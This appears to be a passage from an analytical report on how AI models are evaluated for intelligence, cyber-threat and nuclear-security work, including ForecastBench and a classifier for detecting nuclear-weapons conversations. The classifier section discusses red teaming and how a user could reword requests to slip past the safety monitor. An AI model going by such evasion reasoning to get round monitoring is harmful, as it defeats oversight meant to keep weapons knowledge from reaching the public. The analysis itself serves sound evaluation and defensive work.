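A tester can check for contamination by rewriting the exercise, for example by changing the names, sending the ship to Baltimore and turning the plot on the train into a false lead. If a model scores much lower on the new version, it probably memorized the old one. Software can do such rewriting on a large scale. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes a method that generates documents from a table of invented facts, so a tester can produce a new set with a known answer key whenever the old one leaks. Across 33 models, combining facts from several documents proved much harder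 than finding a fact in one. Some models that were good at finding facts also made facts up.

Rewriting does not make an exercise realistic, however. In Sign of the Crescent, 61 per cent of the reports belong to the plot, and the share in real intelligence traffic is probably far lower. Suppose a model flags 90 per cent of relevant reports and 20 per cent of irrelevant ones. On an exercise with 25 relevant and 16 irrelevant reports, about 88 per cent of the reports it flags will be relevant. If the same 25 reports are among 10,000, it will also flag about 2,000 irrelevant ones, and only about 1 per cent of the reports it flags will be relevant. An analyst could no longer use the output, even though the model's error rates are the same.

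An exercise also contains a plot, and everyone who takes it knows there is one to find. A model that tends to report plots whether or not they exist will do well. To measure false alarms, a trainer would have to include some sets of reports that contain no plot.

### Claims about RAND's own reports

Evaluators can also avoid the secrecy problem by testing only whether a model understands documents that anyone can read. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, using reports from their employer, the research institute RAND. They built a set of claims and asked models to judge how faithful each one was to its source report.

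The answer key has six categories of truthfulness instead of two. The extra categories let the researchers see how models handle unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions. Suppose a report finds that a training programme reduced accidents at three of four army bases, and that the commanders disagree about whether to keep it. "The programme reduced accidents at all four bases" is partly inaccurate. "Accidents did not fall everywhere" is a sound inference. "The programme saved money" is unsupported, since the report does not discuss money. "Commanders want to keep the programme" leaves out their disagreement. With a true-or-false key, the tester would have to label each statement true or false, and would lose distinctions that matter to careful readers of policy reports.

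In preliminary tests, the systems chose the right category between 48 and 54 per cent of the time. This is well above the roughly 17 per cent expected from random guessing among six categories, but an analyst would still have to recheck every answer. A single accuracy figure also treats all mistakes alike. Calling a partly inaccurate claim true is a smaller error than calling an unsupported one true, and a capability map would need to show which of these errors a system tends to make. Abdurahaman and colleagues describe the systems as baseline configurations and recommend trying newer reasoning models, so current systems may well do better.

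The researchers hoped that a model could generate the claims automatically, which would have let them build a large test with little human work. But the model struggled to write complex, high-quality claims, and the researchers had to substantially refine or correct its output. They suggest adding claims that draw on more than one document, since policy analysts often need to find where reports agree and conflict.

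The test measures only whether a model reads faithfully, so a model that accurately repeats an error in a RAND report gets full marks. This is a limitation, but it also makes the method unusually easy to use with classified material. An agency could build the same test from its own secret reports if it had people who can tell what the reports support, even if it did not know how many missiles a country really has.

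### A company's daily threat work

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, built *CyberThreat-Eval* inside the threat-intelligence division of a large technology company and took its questions from real work. Analysts there read public articles about computer attacks and write reports for customers, usually spending several hours on each incident.

The test's three stages are sorting articles (triage), following leads to other web pages (deep search) and drafting a report. In triage, the model also rates how urgent each article is. In drafting, it picks out technical traces the attacker left, such as addresses and file fingerprints, matches the attacker's behaviour to techniques in the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK, and writes accounts of who was responsible and how the attack worked. The table gives results for two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The triage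 figures come from runs in which the models read article summaries.

| Stage | Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Precision on articles worth pursuing | 36% | 40% |
| Triage | Recall on articles worth pursuing | 99% | 91% |
| Deep search | Useful extra pages per incident | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Drafting | Precision on technical traces | 82% | 85% |
| Drafting | Precision on attack techniques | 28% | 35% |
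| Drafting | Recall on attack techniques | 23% | 18% |
| Drafting | Account of the attacker, relevance out of 5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Drafting | Account of how the attack worked, relevance out of 5 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

These results show roughly which tasks the models can do. GPT-4o almost never dropped a good article, but the experts would have rejected nearly two-thirds of those it accepted. That share rose to 70 per cent when it read full articles instead of summaries. GPT-4o copied technical traces fairly reliably, though in one case a model mistook the identifier of a software update for the fingerprint of a malicious file, an error that could mislead an investigator. Naming the attacker's techniques takes more interpretation, and about seven in ten of GPT-4o's answers were wrong. Both models explained how an attack worked better than they explained who had carried it out.

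Different rows have different kinds of answer key. Whether a file fingerprint appears in the article is a matter of fact. The correct urgency of an incident comes from the company's own table, which gives top priority to a phishing campaign against a whole country and second priority to one against a single company. A model that disagrees with that table has departed from company policy rather than made a factual error.

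Senior security experts helped to draft criteria for the written accounts under six headings: relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and attribution to sources. GPT-4o then gave each account a mark from 1 to 5 under every heading. The experts reviewed its judgments on about 100 articles and the researchers revised its instructions over two rounds, after which its judgments agreed with theirs more than 95 per cent of the time. The agreement may be lower on articles not used in the revision.

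Chen and colleagues had good reason to avoid word-overlap scores, because in a pilot a sparse summary outscored a detailed one that the analysts preferred. The analysts' usual complaint about the models was also a lack of detail. For example, one model correctly linked the hacking group WIRTE to Hamas but left out the group's history, usual victims and methods, which the experts' version included.

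Some of the published figures may be unreliable. When tested on accounts of the attacker, o3-mini and a version of GPT-4o with extra training on security data have scores within 0.001 of each other under all six headings. Two different models are unlikely to match so closely, so this may be a copying error. The paper also presents a system that checks a model's drafts against outside databases and collects corrections from experts. According to the text, this system improves precision on technical traces by 26 percentage points, but the detailed results show gains of 2 to 5 points.

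### Measuring the analyst instead of the model

Tests like these are a small part of the field. For *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, searched a public repository of research papers for studies that build or use tests of language models. The number rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, and only about 2 per cent of the total concerned defence. Most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biosecurity. The count comes from a simple search and excludes tests that agencies run in secret. Two per cent of 8,208 would still be about 160 studies, so the defence studies mainly lack variety.

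Jensen and Atalan propose measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Testers would compare how long the task takes, how many errors people make and how reliably the mission succeeds in each case.

The triage results in CyberThreat-Eval suggest that a model with low precision can still save analysts work. GPT-4o's precision was 36 per cent. The reported percentages fit a set in which the experts accepted 99 of the 488 articles and GPT-4o accepted 273, including 98 of the experts' 99. If those counts are right, analysts who let GPT-4o filter the articles would have had 215 fewer to read and would have missed one that mattered, a trade-off many would accept. Uplift can also be negative. Jensen and Atalan cite a study in which software developers took longer to finish a task when they used AI.

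Measuring uplift still requires an answer key. A tester can time an analyst without one but cannot count her errors. Suppose an analyst estimates a country's missile stocks in five hours alone and in two hours with a model. Nobody knows whether either estimate is right, so the tester learns only that the model saves three hours. To measure uplift fully, the tester would need a problem with a known solution, such as a freshly written exercise with a hidden plot. The tester could then split 40 analysts at random into two groups and give only one group a model. Comparing the groups would show whether the model helped analysts find the plot and whether it led them to believe in one that wasn't there.

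### Tendencies without right answers

Some tests in this area need no answer key because they measure a model's tendencies rather than its accuracy. Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies data for training them, worked with the Center for Strategic and International Studies on a benchmark of foreign-policy crises. Experts wrote 400 scenarios and expanded them into 60,000 prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and India. The benchmark is meant to show whether a model leans towards escalation or cooperation, and whether that depends on the country involved.

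A tester can measure such a tendency exactly without deciding what the right response to each crisis would have been. If a model recommends force in 60 of 100 crises when the rival is China and in 35 when it is Russia (invented figures), the gap is 25 points. A headquarters would want to know about that gap before it used the model. But the gap does not show that the model is too aggressive towards China or too mild towards Russia, because an expert might also treat the two countries differently. A tester who wants to call the tendency a mistake needs a standard, such as a government's stated policy, and the score then measures agreement with that policy.

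Results of this kind measure whether a model favors one side, which does not show how well it translates or whether it gets missile counts right. They therefore do not belong on a capability map.

### Whether a substitute predicts the real thing

An agency that chooses a model by its Atlantic Storm score assumes that the score predicts how well the model will do on secret work. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, suggests asking what is being claimed, what the test measured, and whether the two match. Without further evidence, a score for sorting 111 fictional reports does not support the claim that a model can support intelligence analysts.

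The most direct evidence would come from giving the same models both tests. An agency could run ten models inside its own network on past classified questions whose answers it has since confirmed, then compare their scores with those on a public exercise. It would need to publish only the comparison. The two tests would rank three models in the same order by chance one time in six, and five models one time in 120.

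Even if both tests ranked the models in the same order, the agency would still have to check how far scores fall from the exercise to the classified questions, separately for each query type. If every model scored about 95 per cent on the exercise and about 60 per cent on the classified questions, the rankings might agree perfectly while none of the models was fit to use alone.

None of the substitutes described here has published evidence of that kind. Yousuf and colleagues tested models on fictional cases, and Chen and colleagues tested them on public articles. CSIS finds that current practice has no systematic way to measure operational value. An agency may have made the comparison and kept the result secret, but an outside tester could not use it.

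The nearest public evidence is indirect. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* compares CyberThreat-Eval with CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge on which GPT-4o scored 91 per cent and 30 human experts averaged 72. The survey concludes that GPT-4o's lead is an artefact of the quiz format, because the model did much worse on the realistic work in CyberThreat-Eval. The comparison does not prove this, though it may be right. The human experts never took CyberThreat-Eval, so nobody knows whether they would have beaten GPT-4o on it. One model's scores on two tests also cannot show whether models that do better on the quiz do better on realistic work.

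The survey also looked for measurements of how often models invent facts in open-source intelligence work. More than twenty of its 74 studies named this as a concern, but only one had measured the rate from start to finish on an actual system. It reported 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that other researchers cannot reproduce. Since such measurements are rare even for public material, where anyone can check the facts, it is unsurprising that evidence about secret material is hard to find. Those who already hold the answers are best placed to produce it, and one government agency has at least checked invented prompts for a nuclear-risk classifier.

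## The nuclear classifier tested without sharing secrets

That agency was the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to know when users were asking Claude for help with nuclear weapons. NNSA's experts could recognise such requests but could not tell the company everything they knew, and Anthropic could not give the government its users' conversations. In August 2025 the two organisations announced a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which they had tested without either sharing its confidential information.

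### How the two sides built the test

The work began in April 2024 with red teaming, in which NNSA staff tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a secure government environment. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found.

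After a year of this, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's staff see it. The staff turned the list into a classifier that works much like an email spam filter.

To test the classifier, Anthropic started with example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 and quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Anthropic invented them to protect users' privacy. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the classifier had labeled each prompt correctly. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on NNSA's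 feedback and repeated the process.

NNSA had to check the generated prompts because a prompt may not match its intended label. A program generating twenty variations on a harmful request may produce one that is only a question about Cold War history. Someone without NNSA's knowledge might not notice, and would then count the classifier's correct answer as a miss.

Anthropic finally set the classifier to monitor a percentage of real Claude conversations.

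### What the percentages cover

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms on the harmless ones and was right about 96.2 per cent of all prompts. Anthropic's account gives no counts, but these percentages imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful. The only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. If the figures cover the whole set, a total of 316 prompts fits them exactly, though other totals are possible.

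| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

The overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on this mix of prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 73 per cent on the same prompts. In real traffic, where harmful nuclear conversations are rare, a classifier that flagged nothing would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

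Misses and false alarms are easy to confuse and need to be considered separately. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported the 5.2 per cent as harmless conversations that the classifier had marked as harmful, and later corrected the story.

The classifier missed 12 of 231 prompts, so its true miss rate on prompts like these probably lies between 3 and 9 per cent. A determined user could reword a request until one version got through. If each version independently had a 5.2 per cent chance of being missed, the user would have an even chance of getting at least one through in 13 attempts. By then the classifier would probably have flagged most of the others, so a company that reviews a user's whole record is more likely to notice them than the figure for a single prompt suggests.

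### How many false alarms a clean test allows

A result of no false alarms in 85 prompts does not mean that the false-alarm rate is zero. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless prompts. The chance that it flags none of n independent prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. This is a 95 per cent upper bound because, if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean.

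For 85 harmless prompts, the bound is about 3.5 per cent. The next table applies this bound to a hypothetical 200,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects each month.

| Harmless prompts, none flagged | Upper bound on false-alarm rate | False alarms a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3.5% | 7,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

Suppose that 20 harmful conversations also take place that month and the classifier catches 19 of them. The test of 85 prompts is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of either zero or 3.5 per cent. If the rate is zero, reviewers will see only the 19 harmful conversations. At 3.5 per cent, they will also see about 7,000 harmless ones, and reading them all at three minutes each will take some 350 hours.

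More prompts would narrow the range. If an NNSA expert needed two minutes per prompt, checking 3,000 would take 100 hours. Anthropic could collect many of the easy prompts itself, since you don't need a security clearance to tell that a question about a hospital scanner is harmless. The experts could then spend their time on borderline cases, which are more likely to cause false alarms.

The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent. Anthropic generated its prompts from examples, and variations on one example tend to succeed or fail together. If the 85 harmless prompts were close copies of ten originals, they would provide little more evidence than ten prompts, for which the bound is about 26 per cent.

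Trusting the score also means assuming that nobody used the same prompts to improve the classifier. Anthropic adjusted it between rounds, and Axios reports that the company used the synthetic prompts for both training and testing. Anthropic's account does not mention keeping back a fresh set for the final score. If the classifier raised three false alarms in an early round and the company adjusted it until they disappeared, a clean result on those prompts would be weak evidence of how it handles new ones. A tester can avoid this by having whoever holds the secret approve one extra batch of prompts that the developer does not see until the end.

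### What real traffic showed

The bound also applies only to conversations that resemble the test prompts, which were either clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Real conversations were different, and Anthropic found that the classifier flagged some harmless ones about nuclear weapons. For example, when events in the Middle East had put these weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news.

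A second tool, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, corrected these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The additional context showed that people were talking about current events. A second stage can save reviewers a lot of reading, but it can also clear harmful conversations. If it cleared 10 per cent of the harmful conversations that the classifier caught, the share caught overall would fall from 94.8 to about 85 per cent. Anthropic has not published this figure for the second stage. It says that the classifier performed well in real use but gives no rates.

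Misses are harder to find in real traffic than false alarms. Reviewers read what the classifier flags, so a harmful conversation it passes never reaches them. They could read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, but if only one in 100,000 were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none.

Planting harmful conversations gets around this problem, and Anthropic did it by accident. Its red team, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. Because the test was blind and took place in the live system, it is in some ways better evidence than the 300 prompts. But Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the team sent, and someone trying to build a weapon would probably word their prompts more carefully.

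### From labels to an answer key

The project tested a filter for conversations, not what Claude knows about nuclear weapons. The classifier could have scored the same whether Claude's answers to those prompts were expert or useless. To map what a model can do, a tester needs to know whether its answers are right.

NNSA's earlier red teaming came closer to that, since the staff were trying to find out what Claude could reveal, but those results stayed private. Little of this kind is published. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, on a later model, has less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks and about eight pages on biological tests, probably because of secrecy.

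Much of the procedure would still work for an answer key. An agency could write marking rules that outsiders may read, such as counting an estimate as correct if it is within 10 per cent of the true figure. An outside tester could write questions to fit those rules, and the agency could mark the model's answers on its own network and send back the results.

Marks can reveal the correct answers. When NNSA labels a prompt as harmful, Anthropic learns little beyond what it already knew from the list of indicators. But suppose an agency agrees to mark statements about the size of a country's missile stocks as true or false. A tester submits "more than 511", learns that it is false, and then submits "more than 255". Each verdict halves the range, so ten verdicts can identify any number from 0 to 1,023.

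Returning only a total is safer, though a tester can still use totals to work out individual answers. If he submits the same 50 answers twice and changes one of them, any change in the total shows whether the old or the new answer was right. An agency could prevent this by choosing the questions itself, allowing each model one attempt and rounding the result. Those limits would hinder the tester little, because a capability map requires only the share of correct answers for each query type.

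Synthetic cases carry over less well. A prompt written to be harmful already has a label, which the expert only has to confirm, but writing a question about a real country's missiles doesn't supply the answer. The writer can supply one by inventing the country too, but performance on exercises with invented solutions may not predict performance on real work.

NNSA also has first-hand knowledge of nuclear weapons, while an agency grading answers about a foreign arsenal may have only its own estimates to check them against.

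### Whether outsiders can check the claims

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. She thinks the project was mostly for show. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* reports that she called the company's promise both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal, and a classifier that guards them is pointless.

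The test results cannot show whether she is right, because a filter can be accurate whether or not the model behind it contains anything worth protecting. NNSA's red-team findings might show this, but outsiders cannot read them.

However, a model may not need secrets in its training data to produce secret information. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?*, an article on nuclear secrecy law, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. Public facts can therefore add up to something the government wants to keep secret, and a model that has read a great deal of public text might combine them too. Nobody outside the project can check whether Claude could do so usefully.

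Anthropic presents the project as a precaution. It says that as models become more capable, it needs to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge, and that a private company cannot judge nuclear risks alone. That is a reasonable motive for building the classifier before anyone has shown that it is needed. But it does not answer Khlaaf's objection about existing models, since a precaution can be sensible even if today's Claude has nothing to reveal.

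Outsiders also cannot judge the list of indicators, because Anthropic's account describes it but does not reproduce it. If the list left out some route to a weapon, the prompts written from it would probably leave it out too, and the classifier could score 100 per cent while missing every conversation of that kind. Only NNSA could notice the gap. Still, there is a good reason not to publish the list, because it would tell people what to avoid saying.

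Khlaaf has made a related complaint about another Anthropic system. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she objects that the company gave no false-positive rates and that withholding the system prevented experts from validating its claims. Anthropic did publish a false-alarm result for the nuclear classifier, but the complaint about validation still applies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which appeared four months before the classifier, argues more broadly that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering to support claims nobody can verify.

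Outsiders could check some of this without knowing the secret. Anthropic could, without helping anyone build a weapon, publish the number of prompts in each group, whether the final batch was new to the classifier, how many real conversations the classifier had flagged, and how many of those turned out to be harmless.

### Who has taken up the method

Anthropic said in 2025 that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The Forum now lists nuclear risk among its workstreams, alongside biology and cybersecurity, but this doesn't show that another developer has built such a classifier.

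Another company would need NNSA's help as well as Anthropic's method, because someone with the secret knowledge has to check the labels. Anthropic's own access to that help came into doubt in early 2026. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop working with the company's technology, and the Department of Energy began to review all its contracts with Anthropic. A company that loses its partner can keep running the classifier, but it has no authority to check its work when it writes new prompts or changes the system.

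### Government tests that return a verdict

In the nuclear project, NNSA commented on how the classifier had handled particular prompts, but other US government testing keeps both the questions and the marking inside the government. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with their safeguards weakened or removed, so the testers can measure what a model can do rather than what it refuses to do.

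A presidential order signed in June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), goes further. It tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Taking part is voluntary, and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may get a detailed report or little more than the designation.

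A developer given only a designation learns which side of a single threshold its model is on, but not how far from it or why. Like an average score, a designation can also hide which tasks the model does well, such as finding or exploiting software flaws.

The public learns even less. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the framework by early August but had not published it in September. Neither the companies nor the government has to release results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model,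 and called the process "productive".

Test developers can publish scores while keeping the questions secret. In October 2026 CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and Scale AI announced DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. They keep the questions private to prevent contamination. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 models typically answered half of them correctly, and that the best reached roughly 67 per cent. Readers cannot inspect the answer key, but they can see how far apart the models' scores are.

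When the answer key is classified, a mistake in it may go unnoticed for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it, leaving no outside expert in a position to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. These centres would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies, because they depend on the government and several already work for the agencies whose tests they would be checking. Still, a second group of cleared experts could write its own test questions and see whether it reached the same verdicts. A laboratory that had no part in the nuclear classifier project could check the classifier in the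 same way, writing new prompts from its own knowledge and publishing only the rates of misses and false alarms.

A foreign government with its own experts could provide another check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

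## ForecastBench, which scores models after events happen

NNSA's staff could mark Anthropic's prompts because they already knew what a dangerous one looked like. Questions about the future avoid the problems of secrecy and contamination because nobody knows the answers yet, but the tester has to wait to score the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a public test called ForecastBench, in which it asks language models for the probabilities of hundreds of future events, stores their forecasts, and scores them once the outcomes are known. The procedure is similar to the ACE tournament's, but with models in place of most of the people.

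### Where the questions come from

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank of questions that a program updates every night from nine public sources. Four of these are prediction markets or forecasting sites: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. People on these sites have already written questions and attached probabilities to them. *ForecastBench* calls these "market questions". One example is whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by a certain date.

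The other five sources are databases, including ACLED, which records political violence and protests, and FRED, which holds economic statistics. The program turns their figures into dataset questions by filling in a template. One question from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period ending in December than its 30-day average over the previous year. When the paper appeared, the question bank held 4,375 dataset questions and 2,060 market questions.

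The institute draws a new question set every two weeks. It builds the set ten days before the forecasts are due, but developers receive it only 24 hours before the deadline, which makes it hard to answer by hand. Models make one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question. The dataset forecasts are for dates between a week and ten years away, so some made in 2026 will be scored in 2036.

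A program looks up the outcomes each night. For dataset questions, it uses the latest figure in the database, so the answer key can change if ACLED revises its counts. For market questions, it uses the market site's ruling. In the original design, a market question that was still open received a provisional score based on how far the forecast was from the crowd's probability the day before.

To get a human baseline, Karger and colleagues put 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters in July 2024. The superforecasters had nine days, and an average of about eight answered each question. The median superforecaster forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, the median public forecast scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. That model had the market's probabilities in its prompt, and the best model without them scored 0.136. Giving the models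 recent news articles did not help.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, and every later model has answered different questions. A plain average would favour whoever got the easier set, so the institute adjusts each score for difficulty. For market questions in the main ranking, it measures difficulty by how inaccurate the market's forecast was.

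Suppose forecaster A predicts only whether a secure president will lose office this month, and forecaster B predicts only whether a closely contested bill will pass parliament. The president stays in office and the bill passes.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Event | President loses office | Vote passes |
| Outcome | No | Yes |
| Forecast | 15% | 60% |
| Brier score | 0.0225 | 0.16 |
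| Market's probability | 10% | 50% |
| Market's Brier score | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Adjusted score | 0.0125 | −0.09 |

A has a far better plain Brier score, but it did slightly worse than the market on an easy question, while B did much better than the market on a hard one. Subtracting the market's score therefore puts B first. The institute then adds back the average difficulty of the whole question pool to return the scores to a familiar scale. With only these two questions, the average is 0.13, so A ends up with 0.1425 and B with 0.04.

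Dataset questions have no market, so the institute estimates their difficulty from all forecasters' results. It fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a number for the forecaster and a number for the question. Forecasters who answered more than one set of questions make it possible to compare others who had no questions in common. If the superforecasters beat an older language model by 0.03 on the questions they share, and a newer one beats the same older model by 0.01 on a later set, the newer model is estimated to be 0.02 behind the superforecasters. An error in either comparison carries through to this estimate.

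The institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, that the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. That is a good reason to prefer the adjusted ranking, although a simulation can only include the complications its designers thought of.

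Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown results on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50, and one with perfect foresight gets an index of 100. Forecaster A above gets 62.3 and forecaster B gets 80.

The Forecasting Research Institute at first claimed that the index, like the Brier score, gives forecasters their best expected result when they report what they believe. It withdrew the claim in an addendum to its post *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026), after a reader pointed out the mistake. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the error in percentage points. Someone who believes an event is 60 per cent likely can expect an index of 52 by saying 60 per cent (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40), but 60 by saying 100 per cent. The ranking is unaffected because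 the institute averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index.

The index can also change when the forecasts don't, which has already confused readers. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts date from 2024 and their adjusted score had not changed. Dominus shows that the average difficulty that the institute adds back had risen by 37 per cent as new questions resolved. An index from one month therefore can't be compared with one from another.

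### From a clear gap to likely parity

Superforecasters were still ahead of the models in October 2025. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The older GPT-4 had scored 0.131. Models had also overtaken the public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected models to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

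In July 2026 the institute announced its finding in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If they have, they did so a little before the central date. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

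"Parity" here means that a statistical test found no significant difference between the systems and the superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. Such results may mean that the forecasters are equally good, or that there are too few questions to detect a difference. Half of the overall score comes from market questions, and only 57 of those that the superforecasters answered had resolved by August 2026.

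Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Models had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July, 17 entries were ahead of them on a preliminary leaderboard limited to those questions. The institute cautions that the results are more consistent with parity than with models being better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans, but ForecastBench provides much support only for "equal".

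### Objections to the human baseline

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied the same month in *Not So Fast*. It mainly objected that language models have had two years to improve, while the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. The institute lists the same problem among its caveats and says the extrapolation grows less reliable over time. Superforecasters may also have improved since then, partly by using language models. The July result is therefore best read as parity with the superforecasters of 2024. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but the results do not appear to be public yet.

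Karger and colleagues report that about halfway through the nine days they let participants see and discuss one another's forecasts, so Good Judgment's further objection that the superforecasters worked largely alone is overstated. Still, the conditions were worse than the company's own. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, even its most basic commission uses at least 16 superforecasters on a question and lets them update as news arrives.

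The comparison gives the humans one advantage. As a reader of the October 2025 post pointed out, the superforecasters' score comes from their group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's, while a model such as GPT-4.5 forecast alone. This mattered more in 2025 than it does now, because Cassi's system also pools several models.

The dataset questions draw the most criticism. A model can look up a long series of figures and work out a base rate faster than any person, and developers now know the templates and the databases. The institute agrees that machines probably have an advantage on these questions, so it regards market questions as the better test of judgment. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, and cites one on whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

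A machine's advantage on one kind of question is worth recording in a map of AI capabilities. An analyst who wants to know whether riots in the Philippines will increase next month has reason to consult these systems, whether they succeed by judgment or by arithmetic. Problems arise when someone combines the two kinds of question into one score and applies it to a third kind, such as whether an untested leader will back down in a crisis.

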